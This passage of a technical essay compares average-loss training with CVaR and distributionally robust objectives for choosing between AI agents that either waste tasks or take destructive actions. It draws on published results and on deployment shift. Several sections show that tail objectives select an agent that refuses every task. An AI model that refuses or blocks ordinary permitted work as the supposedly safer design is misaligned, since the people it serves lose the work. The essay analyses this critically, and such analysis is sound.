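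Suppose Model C wastes 2% of its tasks, like A, and has a clean log of 10,000 tasks. Average-loss training puts its cost at 0.02, and CVaR can't correct this because reweighting the log can't add an error that isn't in it. To get a mean rate, the engineer must combine the log with a prior belief. The table shows how much that belief affects the result.

| How the engineer treats the clean log | Destructive rate | Cost of C |
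|---|---|---|
| Takes the logged frequency | 0 | 0.02 |
| Starts with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely | 0.01% | 0.12 |
| Gives earlier models' rate of 0.1% the weight of another 10,000 tasks | 0.05% | 0.52 |
| Plans for the highest rate compatible with the log | 0.03% | 0.32 |

With the even starting belief, C looks better than B at 0.16, but hedging against the worst compatible rate reverses that. With the discouraging record of earlier models, the Bayesian estimate is more cautious than the hedge. More testing can make the two methods agree. C costs less than B as long as its destructive rate is below 0.014%, and about 21,400 clean tasks would exclude any higher rate at the 95% level. If another 11,400 tasks pass without a destructive action, both the hedger and the engineer who started from the even belief can choose C.

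### Robust training without a change in conditions

These corrections apply to models that already exist. Defenders of tail objectives might hope that robust training also produces better models, by keeping training from relying on chance patterns in the logged data. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) examines this for a form of distributionally robust optimisation that penalises an adversary for distorting the data. A parameter δ sets the amount of robustness, and δ = 0 is ordinary training on the average.

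One of their problems was to classify tumours in 569 breast-cancer records. With robustness set at δ = 0.2, the mean score (a log-likelihood, for which higher is better) improved by 1.1% and its variance fell by about 33%. At δ = 0.4, the mean was about the same as without robustness and the variance was almost 40% lower. Another problem was to divide money among ten industry portfolios after seeing only 50 months of returns. No amount of robustness improved the mean there, but at δ = 3 the variance fell by 42% and the mean by only 0.07%.

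These percentages are bootstrap estimates. Gotoh and colleagues resampled the data many times, trained on each resample and scored the results on the original data. They also tested the portfolios on three later 50-month periods. In all three, the mean got worse and the variance fell as δ rose from zero.

For small δ, the robust objective is approximately the mean score minus a multiple of δ times the variance, so it moves the decision away from the one with the best mean by a distance proportional to δ. The mean falls only in proportion to δ² because it is flat near its peak, while the variance isn't flat there and falls in proportion to δ. Robustness also makes the decision less sensitive to the sample, which can slightly raise or lower the mean, but this effect vanishes as data accumulate. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) write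 that a gain in mean performance is not guaranteed and is likely to be small. They add that considering *optimistic* distributions as well can always lower the expected cost on new data, which suggests that pessimism isn't what produces the gains.

### Lam's limit on improvement

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proves a stronger negative result. He assumes a decision with a fixed number of adjustable parameters, a smooth cost function and a large sample from the same distribution that the decision will face. He compares average-loss training with any smooth modification of it whose strength λ shrinks to zero as data accumulate, including common forms of distributionally robust optimisation. He measures each by its optimality gap, the difference between the true expected cost of the trained decision and that of the best possible one.

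To leading order, the gap is the weighted squared distance between the trained decision and the best one. With one parameter and convenient units, training misses the best value by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1, so the gap averages 1. A modification that shifts the decision by 0.5 raises the average gap to 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 and its standard deviation from about 1.41 to 1.73. As the sample size n grows, the shift becomes too small to matter if the modification's strength λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, but it comes to dominate the gap if λ shrinks more slowly.

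Lam's conclusion covers the whole distribution of the gap. For any non-decreasing convex function f, the average of f(gap) is at least as high under the modified method, apart from an error that becomes negligible as n grows. The same holds for the gap's CVaR. An engineer who uses that CVaR to measure the risk of an unlucky training sample should therefore still train on the average loss.

The theorem also covers Bayesian methods in problems where the unknown distribution has a known form. In large samples, the plain Bayesian solution and the simplest estimate perform equally well. The corrections for luck described above matter when data about the relevant errors are scarce.

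Lam lists settings in which other methods can do better, such as small samples and problems with very many parameters. In some problems where costs aren't smooth, a robust method also reaches the best decision faster as data accumulate. An AI agent built on a large neural network has far more parameters than its log has destructive actions, so the theorem doesn't show that average-loss training is best for it. The theorem does show that robustness need not help with sampling error, which removes one general argument for tail objectives.

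### What lower variance is worth

Lam and Gotoh et al. agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about whether a 42% reduction in variance is worth a 0.07% loss in the mean.

An expected-utility theorist would see no benefit in making the training objective risk-averse when the score is already a utility. In the portfolio problem, the score was −exp(−R) for a portfolio return of R, which has the same constant absolute risk aversion that Forethought recommends for AIs, so it already includes the investor's caution. Lam likewise holds that any concern about risk belongs in the loss function. He adds that when people use a decision many times, the variance of the average result is the variance of a single result divided by the number of uses. The standard deviation of the cost of one task is about 10 for Model A and 3.2 for Model B. Over a million independent tasks, the standard deviation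 of the average is 0.01 for A and 0.003 for B, both smaller than A's advantage of 0.04 in expected cost.

Gotoh and colleagues value low variance for another reason. Their 2026 paper measures robustness by worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which a decision's expected cost rises as the true distribution begins to move away from the assumed one. For a large family of uncertainty sets, including those that limit relative entropy, this sensitivity equals the standard deviation of the cost, which makes A about three times as fragile as B. The comparison depends on which distortions the engineer fears. If she limits only the total probability that may move between outcomes, the sensitivity is the gap between the highest and lowest possible costs, which is 1,000 for both models.

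On this view, the 0.07% is a very small insurance premium. Lam's argument about repeated use doesn't refute this view, because a wrong distribution affects all million tasks alike. But the insurance is worthwhile only if the distribution may be wrong by more than sampling error, and the premium isn't always so small. Choosing B over A raises the expected cost per task by 0.04, or a third.

### Hedges that should shrink and hedges that should not

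How wrong a distribution may be depends on the source of the error. Sampling error shrinks as the log grows. The relative error in a count of rare events is roughly one divided by the square root of the count, so logging a hundred times as many destructive actions makes the estimated rate about ten times as precise. The table assumes that Model A's logged rates stay the same at every log size.

| Tasks in the log | Destructive actions by A | Highest compatible rate, as a multiple of the logged rate | A's expected cost at that rate | A's CVaR at α = 0.01 |
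|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 4.7 | 0.49 | 10.99 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.19 | 10.99 |
| 1 million | 100 | 1.18 | 0.14 | 10.99 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1.02 | 0.12 | 10.99 |

With a million tasks, even the highest rate compatible with the data, by the same 95% standard, is well below the 1.44 at which B becomes better, so a hedge against only sampling error would choose A. CVaR at a fixed α doesn't respond to the extra data, which makes no sense for a hedge against sampling error. If the mix of tasks never changes, it keeps choosing B and losing 0.04 per task however much data arrive.

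Engineers can also make a shrinking set too large. Many researchers recommend a set that contains the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. In the portfolio problem, Gotoh and colleagues found that these levels correspond to δ of 55, 58 and 63, whereas values between 2 and 5 gave a reasonable balance of mean and variance. Lam attributes part of the excess to the fact that covering the whole true distribution with high confidence requires a larger set than bounding the expected cost of one decision. He considers such bounds useful in high-stakes settings, where someone may need a reliable upper estimate of the cost. An organisation can use such a bound to decide what to promise about a model, but choosing which model to deploy is a separate question.

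A hedge against deployment shift shouldn't shrink just because the log is longer. A hundred million test tasks determine the test rates almost perfectly, but they give hardly any information about how much more common destructive actions will be among real users. The evidence for that comes from earlier releases, and the sample size is the number of releases. If the engineer has seen three releases, and destructive actions were at most four times as common in them as in testing, she has three observations of that ratio. She can reduce the hedge as she sees more releases.

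### Objections to ambiguity aversion

Some economists think this kind of hedging is a mistake even when the probabilities are uncertain. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that if Ellsberg's choices count as rational, then behaviour that most economists consider absurd, such as refusing free information, must count as rational too.

For example, Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone who follows the maxmin rule and considers every mixture of black and yellow possible would rather bet on "black or yellow", which has a sure 2/3 chance of winning, than on "red or yellow", whose chance could be as low as 1/3. Now suppose she will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow and can then switch bets. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, she switches from black, whose chance of winning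 may now be zero, to red, whose chance is at least 1/3. She therefore ends up with "red or yellow", the bet she liked less at the start. If she foresees this, she will pay not to be told.

Marciano Siniscalchi replied in the same year that such a person faces a trade-off between information and commitment. She would welcome the news if she could also bind herself to keep her original bet, as engineers who fix a model's behaviour before release often can. Without that commitment she, like Buchak's sophisticated chooser, pays to stay ignorant, which an expected-cost minimiser never has a reason to do.

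A defender of maxmin can object that nothing in the engineer's records supports equal odds for k = 0.5 and k = 1.5, and that she shouldn't base a decision on a probability she made up. But she may still know something about the odds. Suppose she is confident that the probability of k = 1.5 lies between 30% and 70%. The mean of k then lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and in the worst case A costs 0.14 and B about 0.16, so maxmin now chooses A too. It chose B earlier only because the set of possibilities included certainty that k was 1.5. Maxmin over a range of probabilities differs from expected cost only if the range includes probabilities above 94%, and the engineer should be able to say why she can't exclude them.

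Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer an explanation of Ellsberg's results. In ordinary life, people who offer bets with unknown odds can often manipulate the odds, so it is sensible to distrust such bets, and participants may carry this habit into a laboratory where nobody is cheating. If they are right, the habit is a mistake in the laboratory but still makes sense against an opponent. A deployed agent can face opponents, because hostile users search for inputs on which it fails, and the frequencies in a log of ordinary tasks can't be used to estimate how often they will find one.

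## When the two objectives choose different models

Hedging matters in practice only if it changes which model the engineers deploy. It usually doesn't when every error has the same cost, because CVaR and the average then rank models in the same order.

### One kind of error

Suppose the only possible error has cost c, and a model makes it on a share e of its tasks. If e is at most α, the worst α share of tasks contains all the errors, and the rest of that share consists of tasks that cost nothing. The errors add up to ce per task, and CVaR averages them over a share α, so

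CVaR = c · e / α.

If e is larger than α, the tail contains only errors and CVaR is c. Because c and α are the same for every model, CVaR ranks models with e below α in the same order as the average does, as it did for counts of incidents, and all models with e above α tie.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that no learning method can produce a classifier with a lower CVaR on counted errors than the classifier with the fewest errors. They call this result very pessimistic.

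Zhai and colleagues found an exception for randomized classifiers. Take five classifiers, each wrong on a different 10% of cases. At α = 0.1, each has a CVaR of 1. If the system picks one of the five at random for each case, half of the cases have a 20% chance of an error and the rest have none, so CVaR falls to 0.2. The average error rate is still 10%. They built such mixtures on four benchmark datasets and got better tail performance than methods that train a single classifier.

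The gain depends on treating a case's loss as its *chance* of an error. That makes sense if a case stands for a person who uses the system many times and would otherwise get the wrong answer every time. It makes less sense for the AI agent, because a deletion either happens or it doesn't. If we take CVaR over what actually happened, the random mixture has a CVaR of 1, like the others.

### Robust training of classifiers

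In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved three related theorems about a larger family of methods, in which an adversary may reweight individual examples within a limit on an f-divergence. An f-divergence, such as relative entropy, measures how far apart two distributions are.

One theorem about counted errors shows that, of any two classifiers, the one with the lower error rate on the training distribution also has the lower worst-case error rate, unless the adversary can push both worst-case rates to 100%. Engineers who tune their settings by worst-case error rate will therefore choose the same settings as they would with ordinary tuning.

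In practice, engineers can't train on a count of errors, because the count jumps as the model changes. They use a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which takes many values, so the one-cost argument no longer applies directly. Hu and colleagues show that if the engineers know the true training distribution and the model can represent any function, robust training still gives each case the label that is most probable in the *training* distribution. The theorem assumes a differentiable f and a standard type of loss, which includes the logistic and cross-entropy losses. It covers only cases to which the adversary gives some weight, though at least one robust solution chooses the most probable label everywhere.

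The remaining theorem covers finite data and realistic models, including neural networks, provided that the model outputs a single number. If robust training converges to a solution, ordinary training on a *steeper* loss could converge to it too. A steeper loss multiplies the slope of the original by a factor that never falls as the loss grows. For example, when relative entropy defines the uncertainty set, the adversary's weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), where ℓ is an example's loss and γ depends on the size of the set, so the model in effect minimises the average of exp(ℓ/γ). The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, the model's score in favour of the correct label. With γ = 1, the steeper loss is 1 + e^(−m), which is the exponential loss plus a constant.

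Both losses target the same labels. The steeper one mainly makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled examples. Hu and colleagues note that regression is different, because the training loss is often also the loss that matters in use, and a steeper loss can make the model more robust. The same is true of an agent whose loss is its error cost.

Their remedy is to restrict the adversary. The user sorts the training examples into groups, such as classes or the places where the data came from, and the adversary may change only the mix of groups. For one choice of divergence and a small uncertainty set, the worst-case error rate is then

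average error rate + √δ · (standard deviation of the error rate across groups),

where δ limits the distortion. A model with few errors overall can now score badly if they are concentrated in one group, so the equivalence breaks.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea with linear models on eight datasets. The table shows results for three of them when the class mix may shift. Each cell gives the ordinary error rate, followed by the worst-case error rate over class mixes.

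| Dataset | Average-loss training | Adversary reweights examples | Adversary reweights classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 14.3% / 36.6% | 15.2% / 34.7% | 19.3% / 22.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 10.0% / 14.4% | 11.5% / 15.9% | 12.7% / 13.8% |
| Satellite images | 25.2% / 39.5% | 30.8% / 47.9% | 32.2% / 39.6% |

Four further comparisons, in which the mix of subcategories could shift, bring the total to twelve. The adversary that reweighted examples raised the ordinary error rate in all twelve and lowered the worst case in only two. The grouped adversary lowered the worst case in eleven, but it also raised the ordinary error rate in eleven. The test favours the grouped method because it measures exactly what that method minimises.

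### Several error costs

The AI agent has two kinds of error, so its engineers can't rely on the one-cost result. Let c be the cost of a destructive action. Model A's expected cost is 0.02 + 0.0001c and Model B's is 0.15 + 0.00001c, so B is better when

c > (0.15 − 0.02) / (0.0001 − 0.00001) ≈ 1,444.

CVaR at α = 0.01 works differently. Both models make errors on more than 1% of tasks, so wasted tasks fill whatever part of the tail the destructive actions leave free. If p is the rate of destructive actions, then

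CVaR = 1 + (c − 1) · p / α.

The formula no longer includes the share of wasted tasks. Among models like these, CVaR ranks only by the rate of destructive actions, and it puts B ahead of A for any c above 1. The engineers' judgment that a destructive action is as bad as 1,000 wasted tasks therefore has no effect on the ranking.

The consequences are worse if training can also produce an agent that refuses every task, which is usually easy to achieve.

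| | Expected cost, c = 1,000 | Expected cost, c = 1,500 | CVaR at α = 0.01, c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.12 | 0.17 | 10.99 |
| Model B | 0.16 | 0.165 | 2.0 |
| Refuses every task | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CVaR selects the agent that does nothing. No value of α makes it select Model B, because the do-nothing agent has the lowest CVaR at every α below 0.12 and Model A has the lowest at every α above it.

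Expected cost selects B for any c between 1,444 and 85,000, so changing the cost assigned to a destructive action is enough to get the more cautious model. A blend of the average and CVaR at α = 0.01 also selects B if CVaR gets between about 0.5% and 45% of the weight. I think changing c is the better tool here, because a manager can dispute whether a destructive action is as bad as 1,500 wasted tasks, but not whether CVaR should get 20% of the weight.

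### A price list that moves

Tail objectives can be written as an average of re-priced costs, which makes the comparison with a fixed price more exact. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / α },

where L is the cost and η is an adjustable threshold. Raising η by a small amount adds that amount to the first term, and lowers the second by P(L > η)/α times as much. It therefore pays to raise η as long as more than a share α of tasks cost more than η, and the best η is the (1 − α)-quantile. Costs below the threshold all count the same. Above it, every extra unit of cost counts 1/α times. This is also a steeper loss in Hu and colleagues' sense, with a slope factor of 0 below the kink and 1/α above it.

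The prices for the agent at α = 0.01 depend on how often it goes wrong.

| | Stated cost | Price if errors exceed 1% of tasks (η = 1) | Price if errors are below 1% (η = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done properly | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wasted | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Destructive | 1,000 | 99,901 | 100,000 |

In the middle column a wasted task costs no more than a task done properly. In the last column all the stated costs have simply grown by a factor of 100, so the ranking is the same as under the average. (The middle column assumes that destructive actions themselves stay below 1% of tasks.)

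No fixed list of costs can reproduce both columns. Suppose two better agents both go wrong on fewer than 1% of tasks. In every million tasks, Model D wastes 2,000 and takes 20 destructive actions, while Model E wastes 9,000 and takes 15. Their CVaRs are 2.2 and 2.4, so CVaR selects D, although E would prevent one destructive action for every 1,400 additional wasted tasks. CVaR selected B over A at 1,444 additional wasted tasks per destructive action prevented. With fixed costs, a destructive action would have to count as more than 1,444 wasted tasks to select B over A, and fewer than 1,400 to select D over E.

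Someone who uses CVaR as a hedge can reply that she never meant to fix an exchange rate, and that the implied rate changes because she is planning for a different worst case in each comparison. But engineers who deliberately set the rate at 1,000 will find that their objective applies it only once errors are rarer than α. During training, the implied rate can change as the model improves and the threshold falls.

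### Robust training as weighted training

For any *single* result of robust training, there is usually a fixed weighting that would lead to it. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) studies models trained on the worst of several distributions, such as one for each group of users. If there are finitely many distributions and the expected losses are differentiable, then at any local minimum of the robust problem, the average loss under some mixture of the distributions has zero slope. CVaR on a log fits this description when αn is a whole number. Curi and colleagues point out that its uncertainty set has finitely many corners, one for each way to choose αn examples and weight them equally.

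For infinite families, Słowik and Bottou also require tightness, which prevents probability from escaping to infinity. This condition holds for data in a bounded range, such as images.

A model that minimises the larger of two losses may not minimise their average, even if the average has zero slope there. Consider the losses tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), each with a tiny multiple of w² added, where w is the model's only parameter. The larger of the two is smallest at w = 0, because moving either way raises one of them. Their average is also flat at 0, but it has a local maximum there, so ordinary training on the average would move away from the robust solution. This can't happen if the losses are convex, and the two problems then have the same solutions. Słowik and Bottou think it is unlikely in large networks, and that the usual robust algorithms would fail to find such a point anyway. They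 conclude that, in practice, running one of these algorithms is much like minimising the average loss on well-chosen data.

In the other direction, any local minimum of the average over a mixture is also a local minimum of a *calibrated* robust problem, which subtracts a constant from each distribution's loss before taking the worst. The constants set how much loss is acceptable on each distribution, and someone has to choose them. With equal constants, a group with bad data (blurry photographs, say) can dominate training and raise the loss on the other groups to its own level.

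Słowik and Bottou suggest starting with the lowest loss that a model trained for each group alone can reach. If those losses are unacceptable, robust training is pointless, because no single model can do better on a group than the best model trained for that group alone.

A robust objective therefore still involves a choice of weights, but engineers can't see those weights until training is over. Average-loss training with stated costs makes them explicit from the start. The advantage of the robust objective is that it finds weights nobody could have written down in advance, which helps someone who can say which distributions she fears but not how much each should count.

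### When weights stop mattering

Both approaches assume that weights change the model that training produces, but in large neural networks they may not. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the networks early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relation to the share of test images that a network labelled "dog". On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave the same label, similar to the 78% among networks that differed only in their random starting point.

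A model with too few parameters to fit every example has to get some wrong, and the weights on the examples determine which. A network that can fit the whole log doesn't have to get any wrong, and once its loss is zero on every example, its average, CVaR and worst-case training losses are all zero.

With the usual losses the training loss never quite reaches zero, but the weights still fade. For a large margin m, a logistic loss with weight c is about

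c · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln c)),

so a weight of 1,000 has the same effect as shifting the margin by ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. That is a lot when margins are around 5 and very little when training has pushed them into the hundreds. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of the effect. It rests on the tendency of gradient descent to settle on one particular solution among the many that fit the data.

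Giving more weight to the tail can also leave the final model unchanged. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, allow the weights to change at every step, as they do in most robust methods. In a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples, each step moves the parameters by some combination of the training examples. If the examples are linearly independent, only one such combination fits them all, so every weighting that fits them all ends at the same model. Very wide networks behave almost the same way. The linear result covers CVaR whenever training drives it to zero, because the average loss is never greater than CVaR and so also goes to zero. The theorems for classification require every example to keep some weight, which CVaR doesn't guarantee.

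A small penalty on large parameters doesn't help either. Zhai and colleagues show that the penalty must be strong enough to hurt the fit to the training data before the weights make a real difference. They acknowledge as a limitation that the theory assumes linear or extremely wide models and very long training.

More recent work examines training before that end point. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, the common from the rare by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other by step 183. With weights, it improved on all of them together and had largely caught up by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without weights ends at the same point. *A Theoretical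 Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) likewise concludes that weights bring the training loss closer to the error on the whole population, and that training long enough without them can sometimes compensate.

Weights also keep their influence when engineers retrain only the last layer of a network on data that it can't fit perfectly. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the weight that gives two classes equal error rates, for bell-shaped data and squared loss. If a share π of examples belongs to the rare class and there are δ parameters per example, the weight on that class should be

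(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ / (2π − δ).

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2 this weight is 7, although the classes differ in size only by a factor of 4. If δ is 2π or more, no finite weight can equalise the error rates. Taken literally, this means that a very large log is needed when events are rare. If destructive actions occur on 0.01% of tasks and the last layer has 1,000 parameters, the log would have to contain more than five million tasks.

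Fading may matter less for language models, which engineers often fine-tune briefly. Byrd and Lipton observed that people usually fine-tune BERT, an early language model, for three or four passes through the data, while the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to lose their effect. For longer training, one option is to drop examples. Removing training images of one class did shift predictions towards the other class in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, so they suggest this may be an alternative to weighting when the training set is large. Zhai and colleagues discuss another option, a loss that falls like a power of the margin instead of exponentially. If the loss falls like 1/m³, where m is the margin, a weight of 1,000 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 10, however large the margin grows.

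## Whether worst-case reweighting matches deployment shift

Giving bad outcomes extra weight is a useful hedge only if it prepares the model for the conditions it will meet in deployment. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large US e-commerce company whose model for predicting which customers would leave became much less accurate on customers acquired after a marketing campaign. Researchers found two types of shift, one of them a change in the mix of customers. An engineer who hedges with CVaR assumes something about what such shifts can look like, and she can compare that assumption with measured shifts.

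### What the CVaR set contains

The CVaR adversary may raise no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. Equivalently, a distribution Q is in the set if the training distribution P can be split as

P = αQ + (1 − α)R

for some other distribution R. Q can therefore be any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the log. At α = 0.01 the adversary may delete 99% of the log and keep whichever 1% makes the model look worst.

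Worst-case reweighting suits an organisation that expects its model to do badly on some group but can't identify which one. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, give the example of US lenders, who mostly can't legally ask applicants about race. A bound on the loss in every large subpopulation covers large groups even when nobody recorded who belongs to them.

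The limit on growth matters most for rare types of task. Suppose 1,000 of the million tasks in the agent's log were database migrations, in which the agent moves records from an old system to a new one. All the destructive actions occurred there, 100 for Model A and 10 for Model B, and the wasted tasks occurred evenly among the rest. If migrations make up a share s of tasks in deployment, and each model's error rates on each type stay the same, the expected costs are about

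- Model A: 100s + 0.02(1 − s)
- Model B: 10s + 0.15(1 − s)

| Share of migrations | In the CVaR set at α = 0.01? | Model A | Model B | Refuses every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the log) | Yes | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 1% | Yes | 1.02 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10% | Yes, at the limit | 10.02 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 20% | No | 20.02 | 2.12 | 1 |

A rise from 0.1% to 20% is a factor of 200, which is outside the set, so both models then cost more than their CVaRs of 10.99 and 2.0. One large customer that uses the agent mainly for migrations could cause such a rise. The engineer could cover it by setting α = 0.005, but she would have to know the size of the rise in advance.

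CVaR cannot account for an error that never occurred in training, whatever the choice of α. Model C had a clean log of 10,000 tasks, so its CVaR is at most 1 at every α, even if it would delete the payroll database the first time someone phrased a request in an unfamiliar way.

### Failures selected by their cost

The CVaR set is also too broad, because the adversary picks examples by how badly they turned out. In Model A's worst case at α = 0.01, the agent fails every task. A change of customers is unlikely to produce that. If A fails one spreadsheet task in fifty by chance, a customer who sends only spreadsheet tasks will still get about 49 in fifty done.

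The log's distribution over tasks x and their costs L is P(x) · P(L | x), the mix of tasks times the chances of each cost given the task. Statisticians call a change in P(x) alone covariate shift, and a change in P(L | x) conditional shift. The CVaR adversary can change both, and it raises the expected cost most by putting more weight on unlucky runs, as if they were a type of task.

Duchi and colleagues use a small regression problem to show how a CVaR adversary differs from one limited to covariate shift. In 85% of the examples, x is positive and the target is x plus a lot of random noise. In the other 15%, x is negative and the target is exactly |x|. The model must be a straight line through the origin. Training on average loss gives a slope of 1, which fits the majority trend and has an average error of 0.8 there and 1 on the minority. A slope near 0 gives the two groups similar errors.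 The CVaR adversary mostly selects majority examples where the noise happened to be large, so it overestimates the loss on any real subpopulation. The adversary limited to covariate shift selects the minority.

For that limited adversary, the worst case is the CVaR of E[L | x], the average cost for each input. This is never higher than the ordinary CVaR of the cost itself. The table compares the two at α = 0.02, where x records only whether a task is a migration.

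| | Average cost in the log | Worst covariate shift | Ordinary CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.12 | 5.02 | 6.00 |
| Model B | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1.50 |
| Refuses every task | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary CVaR selects the agent that does nothing. But B's cost is at most 0.64 under every mix in which neither type of task becomes more than 50 times as common, so B beats the do-nothing agent in all of them. Because CVaR is too cautious here, the organisation loses all the work that B would have done.

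Some high costs in the log may also be mistakes, such as routine deletions that an auditor wrongly marked as destructive. *RiskyZoo* (Wong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compares objectives on small synthetic datasets. When the training set over-represented a minority class and the test set did not, CVaR gave three times the accuracy of average-loss training. When only the training labels were corrupted, objectives that play down extreme losses had the lowest average test loss. Under one shift in the mix of labels, averaging only the *lowest* losses did better than averaging all of them. Giving high losses more weight therefore helps under some shifts, but under others it is better to give them less.

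### Narrower sets and the knowledge they need

The simplest remedy, from Hu and colleagues, lets the adversary change only the mix of named groups. Here the groups would be migrations and other tasks, and the engineer could also limit the adversary to mixes with at most 5% migrations. Someone has to name the groups, and the remedy assumes that error rates within each group stay the same. If payroll migrations are far more dangerous than others and become more common, a remedy that treats all migrations alike will not account for the added risk.

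The covariate-shift set of Duchi and colleagues requires an estimate of the average cost, E[L | x], for each input, but it does not require named groups. Researchers can estimate this by running the agent several times on the same task, much as they sometimes ask several annotators to label the same image. The error bound for this method is proportional to the highest possible cost divided by α. With a highest cost of 1,000 and α = 0.01, that ratio is 100,000, so guaranteeing a useful estimate would take an enormous number of runs. Where repetition is impossible, Duchi and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar average costs. The guarantee then weakens quickly as the number of input features grows, though their experimental results were better than the guarantee.

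The difference between the two worst cases also depends on how the inputs are described. Duchi and colleagues point out that the two coincide when the outcome is a deterministic function of x. If x includes the full wording of a request and the state of every file, and the agent always acts the same way in the same situation, then holding P(L | x) fixed no longer narrows the set of shifts. The engineer must therefore decide which differences between tasks matter and which are noise. Duchi and colleagues also warn that holding P(L | x) fixed can be too optimistic. For example, people with the same recorded facts can reoffend at different rates in different groups because of unrecorded differences in income or location. They extend their method to allow for such hidden factors, with a limit on how much these may change the outcomes.

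To protect against cases missing from the log, the adversary's set must contain distributions that give them some probability. Wasserstein sets do this by measuring how far the adversary moves probability between cases, so it can move some to unseen cases close to logged ones. Someone must define "close". If distance is the number of words that differ, "archive the 2019 payroll" and "delete the 2019 payroll" are close but have very different error costs. Suppose that every request has some one-word change that leads the agent to act destructively, at a cost of about 1,000. An adversary that may change one word in one request out of a thousand then adds about 1 to the expected cost. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) argues that relaxed Wasserstein sets can include many distributions inconsistent with the training distribution, which makes decisions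 too cautious.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, study a set that reaches any case at all. It comes from a 1964 model by the statistician Peter Huber, in which a share ε of deployment comes from an arbitrary distribution and the rest from the original one. Chen and colleagues contrast it with CVaR, which only deletes low-cost cases, while Huber's adversary adds new cases of the worst kind. The worst-case cost is

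(1 − ε) · (expected cost) + ε · (highest possible cost).

With ε = 0.1% and a highest cost of 1,000, Model A scores 1.12, B 1.16 and C 1.02. The second term is the same for all three, so they rank as they do under the average. The hedge changes the choice only when some model can't cause the worst outcome. The agent that refuses everything can't, so it scores 1, the lowest of the four, and is chosen. To use this set well, an engineer needs evidence about what each model can do, which the log doesn't contain.

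The formula gives infinity when costs have no upper limit. Chen and colleagues therefore learn from data a region that contains most cases, let the adversary add cases only inside it, and bound the rest separately. With a million calibration examples, the region can be certified at 95% confidence to contain about 99.86% of cases, so migrations, at 0.1% of tasks, could all lie outside it.

### Measured shifts

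Researchers have compared these assumptions with real population changes, mostly in tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained 22 kinds of model, in more than 86,000 configurations, on five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They trained on data from one place or period and tested on data from another. To separate the causes of a drop in accuracy, they compared performance on a mix of inputs common to both settings. Any difference that remains must come from conditional shift, a change in how outcomes depend on inputs.

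| Prediction task | Trained on | Used on | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Changed address | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Long taxi ride | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
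| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger Californians | Older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last setting to produce a covariate shift because the natural shifts between places were mostly conditional. In 87.2% of the 169 pairs of places with a drop of more than 8 points, they attribute most of the drop to conditional shift (their introduction says 80%). They suspect that missing features are the cause, since local economic conditions affect incomes but are not in the table.

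These results count against covariate-shift sets, which would have excluded most of the observed shift. The CVaR set allows conditional shift, but at α = 0.01 it allows far more shift than these data show. Suppose a classifier was 80% accurate on its training distribution. The largest drop in the table would raise its error rate from 20% to 41.6%, about 2.1 times as high, and α = 0.48 would be enough to cover that increase. At α = 0.01, the worst case is a 100% error rate. However, rare errors can grow by larger factors than common ones, and accuracy counts all errors alike, so these data can't show how much more common a destructive action might become.

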